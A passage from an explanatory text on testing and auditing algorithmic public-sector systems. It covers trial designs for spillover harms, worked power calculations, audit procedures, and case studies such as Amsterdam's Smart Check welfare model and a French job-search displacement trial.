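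A comparison of individuals assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome, which statisticians call the *stable unit treatment value assumption*. Suppose the city draws lots for 500 mentoring places among the 1,000 teenagers on its list, who all have a 40% risk of exclusion. Mentoring lowers the winners' risk to 38%. But the winners make new friends in their groups and start skipping lessons with the losers, whose risk rises to 41%. The trial would show a benefit of three percentage points, but one of those points comes from harm to the comparison group.

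Both groups in such a trial also depend on the same model. If mentors' notes distort next year's scores, they may distort them for mentored and unmentored teenagers alike, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the distortion. A trial that ends after one term will miss effects that take longer to appear, such as a head teacher's decision to drop counselling from next year's timetable.

### Comparing whole neighbourhoods

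Suppose the city mentors 1,000 teenagers and prevents 20 exclusions among them, but the exclusion rate among the other 19,000 rises by 0.15 percentage points. That adds 28.5 exclusions, so the city has 8.5 more than it would have had without the programme. The limit in the principle table was fewer than ten extra exclusions for 20 prevented, and 28.5 is almost three times that.

To detect harm outside the mentored group, the city can randomise neighbourhoods in a *cluster-randomised trial*. It draws 20 of its 40 neighbourhoods by lot, offers mentoring there, and counts exclusions among all 500 teenagers in each of the 40. The other 20 get mentoring later if the results are good. The model should list teenagers to mentor in every neighbourhood, but the comparison neighbourhoods' lists should stay sealed until the trial ends. Analysts can then compare the mentored teenagers with those listed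 in the comparison neighbourhoods, and compare the friends of the two groups.

Spillovers can cross neighbourhood boundaries, so two neighbourhoods that share a secondary school should get the same assignment, even though this leaves the city with fewer units to compare. The model can also carry effects between the two halves of the city, because its predictions can change the outcomes that later models learn from. The city should either avoid retraining the model during the trial or train a separate version for each half.

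### Varying the share of people who get help

A French trial went further and varied how many people in each place were offered help. In 2007 the government hired private agencies to give intensive job-search support to graduates under 30 who were struggling to find stable work. A graduate with a good adviser may get a job that another graduate would have got. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used a *two-stage design* to measure this effect in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* They first randomly assigned each of 235 local job markets a share of eligible jobseekers to be offered support: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. They then drew lots within each market to decide who got the offer.

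Eight months later, among people who had no job at the start, those offered support were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than those in the same markets who were not offered it. An ordinary trial would have produced that figure. But the people not offered support were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than jobseekers in markets where nobody received it. Compared with jobseekers in those markets, people offered support were only about 0.4 points more likely to have a long-term job, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

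Only about a third of the people offered the programme enrolled. For every 1,000 who did, Crépon and colleagues estimate that 36 found a long-term job because of the programme, while 48 of the 2,300 unsupported people around them missed out on one. Comparing people within the same markets would have given an estimate of 57 jobs gained instead of 36. By 12 months, the programme's effects on employment had disappeared.

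These estimates are uncertain. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and the researchers found no net gain in jobs but do not claim that the programme caused a net loss. The losses were clearest in weak job markets, at 7.7 points, which makes sense if jobseekers there compete for fewer vacancies. Even with 235 markets, the researchers could not show that the losses grew as more people received support. They also had no data on ineligible jobseekers, such as people without degrees, who may also have lost jobs to the graduates.

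The city could use a similar design if its model named 50 teenagers in each neighbourhood instead of 25. Ten neighbourhoods would get no places, 20 would get places for half of the names, drawn by lot, and ten would get places for all of them, for a total of 1,000 places. The city could then compare listed teenagers who lose the draw with listed teenagers in neighbourhoods without any mentoring. If those who lose the draw do worse, mentoring is probably harming people who don't receive it. The city could also test whether mentoring works less well when more of a neighbourhood's troubled teenagers attend together. However, this design splits the neighbourhoods into smaller groups, so each comparison is less precise.

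### How small an effect could the trial detect?

Teenagers in the same neighbourhood share schools, head teachers and friends, so their outcomes tend to be similar. The *intra-cluster correlation*, written ρ (rho), is the share of total variation that lies between neighbourhoods. If the average exclusion rate is 5%, even a ρ of 0.01 means that a neighbourhood's underlying rate typically differs from the average by about 2.2 percentage points.

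The *design effect* shows how much this similarity costs. For neighbourhoods with m teenagers each, it is

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 499 × 0.01 = 5.99

The city's 20,000 teenagers therefore provide about as much information as 3,340 unrelated ones.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The smallest change that a trial can detect on those terms is about 2.8 standard errors. If the city could randomise teenagers one by one, with 10,000 in each group, that would be

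2.8 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 percentage points. Randomising neighbourhoods multiplies this by √5.99, or 2.45, which gives about 2.1 points. The city has a few ways to improve on that:

| Design | Smallest detectable change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 20,000 teenagers randomised one by one | 0.9 |
| 40 neighbourhoods with 500 teenagers each | 2.1 |
| 40 neighbourhoods with 1,000 teenagers each | 2.0 |
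| 80 neighbourhoods with 500 teenagers each | 1.5 |
| 40 neighbourhoods with 500 each, adjusted for last year's rates | 1.5 |

Adding neighbourhoods helps much more than adding teenagers to each one. The adjustment in the last row takes almost no extra work, since schools already have last year's records. That row assumes a correlation of 0.7 between a neighbourhood's exclusion rates in one year and the next.

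Even so, the trial is far too small to detect the harm in the example. A change of 2.1 points means more than ten extra exclusions in a neighbourhood that normally has 25. Detecting a rise of 0.15 points would take nearly 8,000 neighbourhoods. Detecting a rise from 5% to just over 5.6% among 100 close friends in each neighbourhood would take about 750 neighbourhoods. The benefit to participants is also hard to detect. If 500 of the 1,000 listed teenagers got a place by lottery, the gap between winners and losers would have to be almost nine points to be detectable, but the city expects only two.

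The city should publish these figures before the trial starts, because they determine what a finding of "no significant harm" would mean. Even if the two halves of the city ended up with identical exclusion rates, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of citywide mentoring would run from about 300 fewer exclusions a year to about 300 more. That result would rule out a disastrous increase in exclusions but would not show that the programme is safe.

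The trial has a better chance of detecting the early signs on the team's list of harm paths. Suppose teenagers skip ten lessons a year on average, with a standard deviation of ten and the same intra-cluster correlation. The trial could then detect an increase of about one lesson, or 10%, whereas the exclusion rate would have to rise by more than 40% to be detected. Skipped lessons matter less than exclusions, but if they increase among the friends of mentored teenagers, the city has reason to act before exclusions follow. The city could also pool its results with those of other cities that run the same trial.

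### A trial in which AI recommendations helped

The purpose of some programmes is to create spillovers. To prevent HIV among homeless young people, health workers often train a few of them as peer leaders, who then talk to their friends about condoms and testing. They usually choose the most popular ones. In *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention in youth*, Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020) tested whether an AI system could choose better peer leaders.

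Their system relied on asking roughly a fifth of the participants whom they regularly spent time with. Nobody knew how likely a young person was to pass on advice, so the system considered many possible probabilities. For each one, it compared how many people a given set of leaders would reach with the most that any set could reach. It then searched for a set that would come reasonably close to that maximum whatever the true probability was. It also allowed for half of those invited not turning up, and adjusted later invitations according to who had come.

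The trial enrolled 713 young people at three drop-in centres in a large American city. Each centre hosted three groups, at least six months apart: one with leaders chosen by the system, one with the most popular young people as leaders, and one with no leaders. Everyone, leader or not, answered questions about their own behaviour, so the trial measured the effect on the whole group.

Participants in groups whose leaders were chosen by the system had 31% lower odds of reporting recent anal sex without a condom than those in groups without leaders, after adjustment for background and earlier behaviour (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.98). The reduction for vaginal sex without a condom was smaller and not statistically significant (0.78, 0.57 to 1.04). In groups with popular leaders, the odds ratios were 0.80 for anal sex and 0.88 for vaginal sex, and neither was significant.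 Most of the improvement with the system's leaders came within a month, which matters because many young people leave a centre within half a year.

Wilder and colleagues conclude that the system did better than the standard method of choosing popular leaders, but the evidence is weak because the two methods' confidence intervals overlap almost completely (for anal sex, the interval for popular leaders runs from 0.55 to 1.17). The comparison with no leaders is stronger but also has problems. The answers were self-reported, and 42% of participants missed the three-month survey. The researchers also assigned whole groups instead of randomising individuals, and there were only nine groups. With about 79 people per group, an intra-cluster correlation of just 0.01 gives a design effect of 1.78. If the published interval does not already allow for this, the corrected one would run from roughly 0.43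 to 1.10, a range that includes 1 (no effect). The trial is encouraging, and a larger one with more groups would be worth the money.

The researchers had learned a lot from small pilots. They had hoped to map friendships through Facebook, but many participants weren't connected there to the people they spent time with. *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders* (Rice, Petering and colleagues, 2016) reports on an early pilot with 62 young people. The share who had recently had an HIV test rose from 58% to 76% over three months, while condom use hardly changed. The city could likewise run its mentoring groups in two neighbourhoods for a term before the trial. Two neighbourhoods would be too few to measure exclusions, but enough to find out whether mentors label their notes and whether teachers get hold of the list.

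### Experiments on social media feeds

Researchers can now test changes to a social media feed without the platform's help by having volunteers install a browser extension that reorders, removes or adds posts. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes one such experiment, which moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. People who saw more of these posts felt more hostile towards the other political side, and people who saw fewer felt less hostile.

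*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used the method on a larger scale during the 2024 American election campaign. Its 9,386 participants used Facebook, X or Reddit with an extension that could apply one of five alternative rankings. Four were designed to reduce polarisation, and the fifth added news. The researchers combined records of what people saw and did with several rounds of surveys. They found statistically significant effects on polarisation, positive experiences and active time on the platforms.

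These experiments let outsiders test a platform even if the company that runs it would rather they didn't. But they change the feeds of scattered individuals, whose friends still see the ordinary ranking. If a platform adopted the new ranking for everyone, people who write angry posts would get fewer readers and might write something else or leave, but an extension cannot be used to measure these effects. A platform could come closer to measuring them by switching the ranking for whole groups of users who mostly interact with one another, as the city does with neighbourhoods.

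### How long to keep measuring

The right length of follow-up depends on how long the slowest important harm takes to develop. In the French trial, a survey at eight months would have shown a gain that had vanished by the twelfth month. On the video platform, late-night use was still higher eight weeks after a one-week campaign. The city retrains its model every year, so it should follow both halves for at least two years. Otherwise it will not see who is on a list made with mentors' notes, or what happens to them.

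The city will want to extend mentoring to every neighbourhood as soon as the results look good. But it would then have no way to tell what would have happened without the programme, so it couldn't measure any harm from later changes in the model or the schools. To keep a comparison, it could leave a few neighbourhoods out of the programme for longer and pool their figures over several years. It could also hide the scores of a random tenth of pupils from all staff, while letting teachers nominate those pupils for mentoring as usual. Their records would show how similar teenagers fare when nobody reacts to a score. Some of these pupils may miss out on help, so the city should review the arrangement every year and end it if there is strong evidence that scores help.

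Measuring what happens after mentoring stops is also useful. If teachers give a boy fewer detentions once he leaves the programme, they were probably reacting to his being in it. If the detentions continue, he may have gained a lasting reputation.

### Naming harms in advance

Before the trial, the team should write down which harms it will test for, how it will measure them, how large each would have to be to matter, and which results would lead it to pause the programme. The main outcome should cover everyone in the neighbourhood and include unexplained absences.

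Without such a plan, analysts can search through dozens of outcomes and subgroups until something looks significant. If the city runs independent tests for six harms, none of which exist, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold would reduce that risk but make real harms easier to miss. When testing for harms, it is usually better to keep the ordinary threshold and treat a positive result as a reason to investigate.

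Unexpected findings still belong in the report, labelled as unexpected. In the French trial, men without an offer seemed to lose out, while women without one did not. Crépon and colleagues had not expected this and say they have no solid explanation for it. A government that restricted the programme to women on that basis might be acting on a coincidence.

### Consent when the trial covers everyone

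A family can refuse mentoring but can't opt out of living in a neighbourhood where other teenagers are mentored. The 19,000 teenagers not on the list never agreed to take part, and some may be harmed. The city should announce the trial publicly, explain the possible harms in plain language, and ask an ethics committee that includes parents and young people to approve it. It can count exclusions from existing records without asking each family, but surveys about friends and safety should be voluntary.

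Being open about the purpose can also improve the data. Wilder and colleagues found that homeless young people were much more willing to name their friends when researchers explained that a computer program would use the names to choose peer leaders. The team also met regularly with an advisory board that included staff from each centre.

If the city cannot train enough mentors to start everywhere at once, some neighbourhoods will have to wait even without a trial, and a lottery is a fair way to decide which. Some councillors may still object that it is unfair to withhold mentoring from half the city. Their objection would be much stronger if the city already knew that mentoring worked.

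### When a trial is not possible

Sometimes a law requires a system to start everywhere on the same day, or a council has already launched it. Even then, a before-and-after comparison is a poor substitute for a trial. After New Jersey introduced an algorithmic risk assessment for defendants awaiting trial, pretrial detention fell by 67%. Liu and colleagues warn that such tools often arrive alongside other reforms, which makes it hard to tell how much of a change like this the tool caused.

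If mentoring has started in some neighbourhoods but not others, the city can compare how the exclusion rate changed in each group. Suppose it rises from 5.0% to 5.4% where mentoring began and from 4.0% to 4.2% elsewhere. The estimated effect is an increase of 0.2 percentage points. This estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without mentoring, so the team should check whether their rates moved together in earlier years. If the city sent mentors first to the neighbourhoods where exclusions were rising fastest, the programme would look harmful even if it had no effect.

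The city can also compare teenagers just above the model's cut-off with those just below it. The teenager ranked 995th differs little from the one ranked 1,005th, but only the 995th is recommended for mentoring. This comparison can show whether mentoring helps teenagers near the cut-off, but not whether it helps those at the top of the list. Like a lottery among individuals, it can also miss effects that spread from one teenager to another, because the two being compared may be friends.

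## Auditing a system in use

After a trial ends, the system stays in use while developers retrain the model, experienced caseworkers leave, and head teachers find new ways to keep exclusions off the record. An audit checks whether the programme still does what the city promised. Without a comparison group, an audit can rarely prove that mentoring caused a change, but it can find broken promises and early signs of harm.

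Auditors have to check for harm as well as whether the system runs as designed. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) separates reliability from harm to society with the example of a power plant, which can produce electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings. Similarly, the city's model could deliver an accurate list on time every September while making teachers suspicious of everyone on it.

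### The eight steps

For the youth programme, an audit could go as follows:

| Step | Evidence the auditors need | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the criteria | The written statement, the principle table and the list of harm paths, all with dates | Someone relaxed a limit after seeing the results |
| Secure access | A signed agreement on which records, model versions and people the auditors can see | The head of data chooses which files they read |
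| Reconstruct events | For each teenager, the score, the model version, the caseworker's decision and the family's answer | The model listed 1,000 names, but only 870 decisions are on record |
| Test the data and the model | Training data, old versions of the model, and youth workers' own assessments | Pupils who behave alike get higher scores at strict schools |
| Test decisions | Caseworkers' reasons, with times | The same sentence justifies 200 approvals |
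| Test outcomes | Exclusions and unexplained absences among mentored teenagers, their friends and everyone else | Recorded exclusions fall while unexplained absences rise |
| Interview people | Private conversations with staff and with families who accepted, refused or never got an offer | Every consent form has a signature, but parents thought they had no choice |
| Report | All of the above, plus a list of what the auditors asked for and did not get | "No harm found", with no estimate of how much harm the audit could have missed |

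Missing records can bias an audit. The 130 missing decisions are a minor problem if they are a random mix. But if most of them concern families who refused, the audit will undercount refusals, and nobody can check whether schools held a refusal against a child.

Auditors need to test caseworkers' decisions separately because a high approval rate is ambiguous. A caseworker who approves 97 names out of 100 may have received a good list or may have stopped reading it. The time she takes helps distinguish the two, since reviewing 100 files in 25 minutes leaves 15 seconds for each. Auditors need tests designed specifically to find out whether she still uses her own moral judgement.

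### Three levels of access

How much an audit can establish depends largely on what the auditors can see:

| Access | What auditors can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the organisation | Training data, every version of the model, individual files and staff | They work for the organisation they are judging |
| Outside, with data | Code and records, or totals that the organisation calculates for them | They have to trust the organisation's data and calculations |
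| Outside, without cooperation | What test accounts or volunteers receive from the system | They cannot see how the system treats everyone else |

Raji and colleagues describe a staged audit that insiders carry out before launch. In the *scoping* stage, auditors review the system's purpose and its likely effects on society. In *mapping*, they identify who is building each part and interview them. In *artifact collection*, they gather documents about the data and the model, and write any that are missing. In *testing*, their checks include deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and they then rank the risks by likelihood and severity. In *reflection*, they compare the results with the organisation's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers, or the organisation drops the project. In the paper's invented example, a photo booth that detects smiles can go ahead after some changes,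 while a tool that screens families for child abuse may have to be cancelled. The city's audit needs more steps because there are now real decisions and outcomes to examine.

Internal auditors can see training data and early versions of a model, which companies often keep secret. But Raji and colleagues acknowledge that these auditors share an interest with the organisation, and warn that an audit can turn into a way of managing its reputation. The city could reduce this problem by having its auditors report to the council rather than to the programme director.

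Outside auditors ideally get the training data, the model file and the code. Lighthouse Reports, an organisation of investigative journalists, spent two years trying to get these for one city's welfare model. Amsterdam was more open about its own model and released the code and documentation. European data protection law prevented it from releasing individual records, so the journalists designed tests for the city to run and received only totals. Lighthouse Reports accepts that the city could have supplied wrong or invented figures, though it saw no sign of this. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results.

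Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused to say how many people its fraud model had flagged. It even withheld information it had already published in its annual reports, according to Lighthouse Reports (2024). The journalists still got totals for the outcomes of investigations into a sample of flagged cases, along with demographic data, according to Amnesty International. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* found that among people who had made no mistakes, the model flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on below-median incomes and people without a degree more often than others. The agency suspended the model after the data protection authority intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*.

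Outsiders who have no data from the organisation can open test accounts or ask volunteers to donate records of what the system showed them. These methods work for a social media feed or a chatbot, which anyone can use. They would hardly work for the city's list, because outsiders can't enrol a fictitious 14-year-old at a school. They could collect letters from families who received an offer, but families the city never contacted would have no record to donate.

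### Changing one thing and asking again

If a feed shows someone only dog videos, the recommender may have narrowed her interests, or she may ignore everything except dogs. *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to argue that auditors cannot judge a recommender from its output alone. The output depends on the algorithm, the user's history, and the data from other users that trained the system. To separate these influences, auditors change one input and see how the recommendations change.

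The procedure has three steps. The auditors decide which changes to allow, then define the outcome, usually the next recommendation, and then choose a measure that compares outcomes across the changes. Akpinar and colleagues discuss two such measures:

- *Reachability* is the highest probability that a user can get a particular item recommended by changing at most B entries in her own history. In symbols, it is max P(Yʷ = k), where k is the item, w is one of the allowed changes and Yʷ is the recommendation after that change.
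- *Stability* concerns changes to other people's data. Auditors alter the data of up to B other users and measure the largest resulting change in this user's recommendation. They have to decide what counts as large, since swapping one dog video for another hardly matters.

Suppose a cleaner has qualified as a care assistant, but a job site keeps showing her cleaning work. Auditors copy her history into test accounts and change up to three entries in each, such as a search or a saved advert. If even the account that is shown a certain care job most often sees it in only 2 of 100 tries, the job's estimated reachability is 0.02, which means she has very little control over whether she sees it.

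Stability is harder to test from outside because the test requires changing the system's training data. Auditors would need many fake accounts, which could disturb real people's recommendations. Akpinar and colleagues propose these measures but do not try them on a live platform. Even a successful test would show only how the system responds to an account's history, not how its recommendations affect the person who receives them.

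The city's internal auditors can run a similar test on stored copies of the model. They take a boy's file, replace his strict school with a lenient one and change nothing else. If his predicted risk falls from 40% to 28%, the prediction depends on the school. If it doesn't change, it may still reflect school policy through other entries, such as his number of suspensions, so the auditors also need the youth workers' assessments.

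### What a selection ratio leaves out

Many audits compare how often a system selects people from different groups. Suppose half the city's 20,000 teenagers attend strict schools and half attend lenient ones. The model recommends 600 teenagers at strict schools, or 6%, and 400 at lenient schools, or 4%. The ratio of the two rates is 4/6, or 67%, which is below the 80% in the city's principle table.

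But the city promised equal access to teenagers in similar difficulty, so its limit does not apply to these raw rates. Suppose youth workers would judge 900 teenagers at strict schools to be in serious difficulty, of whom 450 get an offer, and 600 at lenient schools, of whom 300 do. The offer rate is 50% in both groups and the ratio is 1, so the city keeps its promise even though the raw ratio looks bad.

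Neither ratio measures whether mentoring helped, and the raw ratio is 0.67 whether mentoring prevents exclusions or causes them. If mentoring prevents six exclusions for every 100 places, strict schools have 36 fewer exclusions and lenient schools 24 fewer. If it causes five for every 100 places, strict schools have 30 more and lenient schools 20 more, so pupils at lenient schools are better off for having fewer places.

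### People the system did not recommend

Auditors could not have calculated the 50% offer rate from the list alone. They would find that 750 of the 1,000 teenagers on it are in serious difficulty, but not that the model missed another 750. To find those it missed, they would have to examine teenagers the model did not recommend.

Suppose youth workers assess a random 300 of the other 19,000 teenagers and judge 12 of them, or 4%, to be in serious difficulty. That suggests about 760 among the 19,000, although the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about 400 to 1,300. Twelve teenagers are also too few to compare strict schools with lenient ones. The auditors could learn more from the same number of assessments by sampling more heavily among teenagers who scored just below the cut-off, where most of the missed cases probably are, and giving each of those teenagers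 less weight in the estimate.

Sampling these teenagers also helps to detect harm to people outside the programme, such as the friends of mentored teenagers, and can interrupt a feedback loop. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) advises Dutch councils on choosing which welfare recipients to re-examine. It recommends continuous random samples alongside any risk profile, so that extra checks on one group do not keep pushing up its scores. Random welfare checks will put some people through a stressful inquiry they would otherwise have avoided. A youth worker's assessment is less of a burden, but families should still be able to refuse it.

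### No harm in 300 files

Suppose the auditors draw 300 school files at random from all 20,000 teenagers and find no serious harm from the programme. If the programme had seriously harmed 1% of teenagers, the chance of drawing 300 files without a single case would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

As a rule of thumb, when a random sample of n files contains no cases of a harm, auditors can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. If they read 300 teenagers' files and find no cases, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 200 teenagers in a city with 20,000 of them. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the auditors would have to read 3,000 files.

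The calculation also assumes that every harm is visible in the file. If half of all serious harms leave no trace there, the upper limit doubles to about 2%, or 400 teenagers. This is a real possibility, because a head teacher who asks parents to keep a boy at home has a reason not to write it down. Auditors might find these unrecorded harms by talking to families, but not by reading more files.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

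When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or turn up at their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening for social assistance. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found real errors, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

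The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 data points about each applicant, including their assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for these, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose predictions are fairly easy to trace. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

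One weakness of the training data was that more than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The label was also partly a matter of opinion.

To check for bias, the city had to decide what to count. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
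| Share whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants, but the last looks worse for Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were labelled as deserving investigation. When such rates differ, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

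The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch nationals.

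The developers tried to correct the model by *reweighting* its training data. They gave cases that had deserved investigation less weight if the person had a non-Western nationality and more weight if the person had a Western one. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. In a new test, the model wrongly flagged both groups about equally often, and it seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

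In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying applications that deserved investigation. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged more people because the cut-off was too low, but cannot clearly explain why the bias reversed. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council he was ending the pilot. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

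Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 12% of the men and 14.6% of the women, which is 22% more. A model equally likely to wrongly flag men and women would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The project manager, Paul de Koning, said that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, and he wanted about 12 more months of testing. He described the evidence fairly, but that uncertainty was also a good reason to stop using the model on people who needed the money.

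The pilot is hard to reconstruct because accounts of it conflict. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August 2023, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, dates it from April to July. Pulitzer Center reports that a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The comparison matters because the city then went back to caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this too was a decision in favour of a biased process. Having caseworkers check the same applications in parallel could have shown which of the two was worse.

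The city's tests caught bias in the first model, in its own staff and in the live pilot, and the city acted on what it found. But nobody had thought to test for bias against parents. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag them, and that reweighting had made this worse. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had similarly warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. Auditors can look for overlooked groups by having software sort people into clusters, then checking whether the system treats any cluster unusually. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) did this with 214,599 students whom a Dutch agency had scored on the risk that they were wrongly claiming a grant for living away from home.

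De Zwart's main objection was that the city shouldn't use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, however well it tests the model. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and advocates, also wanted the experiment to stop. In March 2022 it called the model "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's input as valuable, and that input led the city to use fewer data points and stop using age. But the council could only influence the design, and the city went ahead with the experiment against its advice.

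Critics also thought the city was working on the wrong problem. Members of the council were more worried about benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and about having to document every small change in their lives. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, asked whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. A bias test cannot resolve these objections, because it cannot show whether the city should be looking for suspicious applications at all.

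### Finding harms that nobody listed

Complaints are the most obvious evidence of unexpected harms, but a single complaint may reveal very little. If a mother says that a teacher has picked on her son since he joined the programme, she may be describing a personal quarrel. Suppose the city receives 30 such complaints, and 18 come from three schools with only 75 of the 1,000 mentored teenagers. If complaints were spread evenly among the teenagers, those schools would account for about two. That difference is a good reason to visit the schools, although one of them may simply have an active parents' group.

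*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many reporting systems never pool reports in this way, and seem to have had little impact beyond the individual reports. It contrasts them with VAERS, the American system for reporting health problems after vaccination, which is concerned with patterns across reports rather than any single one. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes a framework for identifying systemic harms from individual reports. The city first needs a common format that records the school, the date and what happened, without requiring the family to prove that the programme was to blame.

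People who know a community can also recognise harms that an outsider would overlook. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes four one-hour workshops held in March 2025 with 22 public school teachers in Hawaiʻi, where schools have to teach Hawaiian language and culture. The researchers showed the teachers a maths puzzle that a chatbot had written for children in Honolulu, about three friends picking pineapples. An ordinary accuracy check would reveal that one child must have picked 4.8 pineapples, but it would miss the teachers' concern that pineapples do not represent their pupils' lives and recall the plantations' part in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi.

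The teachers described five kinds of misrepresentation: false statements, shallow references to Hawaiian culture, a Western view of history, a lack of diversity, and treating Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past. One teacher had noticed ChatGPT mixing up two traditional stories about Māui that her pupils had to learn. The teachers wanted tools that would flag problems, show whose perspective an answer reflected, and trace its sources. Because genealogy is central to Hawaiian culture, they wanted something like a family tree of the knowledge, showing whom it came from and who had passed it on.

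The researchers deliberately chose problematic examples, which may have prompted some of these concerns, but half the teachers said they had already come across biased output themselves. The study shows what such auditors notice, but not yet that the tools they designed would catch more harm in daily use. Zhao and colleagues also argue that auditing should be a community process, in which people decide together who takes part and what the audit should achieve. In the city, teenagers and parents could help to write the interview questions. They might point out that an invitation on the school's headed paper feels like an order, even if it contains the word "voluntary".

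Public commentary can include reports of harm from people who would never contact an organisation. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. The model identified 575,000 as being about harm from AI and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. User frustration was by far the largest category, with 45% of these posts, many of them about routine annoyances.

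Some of the other subcategories were missing from the expert list that the researchers used for comparison. One was unfair treatment of gig workers by the algorithms that set their pay. Another was grief over the loss of an AI companion, with about 8,500 posts. These posts surged within days when OpenAI replaced the model GPT-4o in August 2025, and again when it retired the model for good in February 2026. The Reddit categories, in turn, left out three broad concerns on the expert list, including the concentration of power.

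Rowe and colleagues report that the filter finds 97% of relevant posts, but the true share may be closer to 80%. The 97% comes from a check of 100 posts, in which 35 of the 50 the filter had kept were about harm from AI, as was one of the 50 it had discarded. Overall, the filter discarded far more posts than it kept, so one miss in 50 could mean as many as 100,000 missed posts. Any estimate based on that one missed post is very rough.

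Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and nobody has verified their posts. Over 70% of the posts concern harm to the author, so the method detects spillovers poorly. If a girl in the city starts skipping school because a friend made new friends in a mentoring group, neither she nor her parents will write a post blaming an algorithm. Rowe and colleagues see their method as a way to look for problems that deserve closer study. The city could use it in the same way on complaints and helpline calls, which would cover more of the families it serves than Reddit does.

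### Reporting the limits

An audit report should let readers work out what the auditors could have missed. Lighthouse Reports published its code, the totals it received from Amsterdam, and the discrepancies it could not explain. The city's own entry in the Algorithm Register is a less helpful example. It marks Smart Check as out of use, but after a change in September 2025 it still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot, including that the model can assess applications better than staff.

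The youth programme's auditors might write: "We found no serious harm in 300 randomly drawn files. The true rate could still be about 1%, or 200 teenagers, and higher if schools leave harms out of their files. We asked 12 schools for their counselling timetables and received nine." A councillor who reads this can ask about the three schools that did not send theirs.

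## Testing whether the recommendations keep to the stated principles

If every family on the city's list is glad to accept mentoring, the programme will have a consent form for each one, whether or not anyone cares about consent. By counting the forms, auditors can learn that the programme met its consent requirement, but not what staff or software would do if a form were missing and a place were about to go unused. Auditors can detect a lack of commitment to an ethical principle only when the principle conflicts with a target. They can wait for such a conflict or create one as a test.

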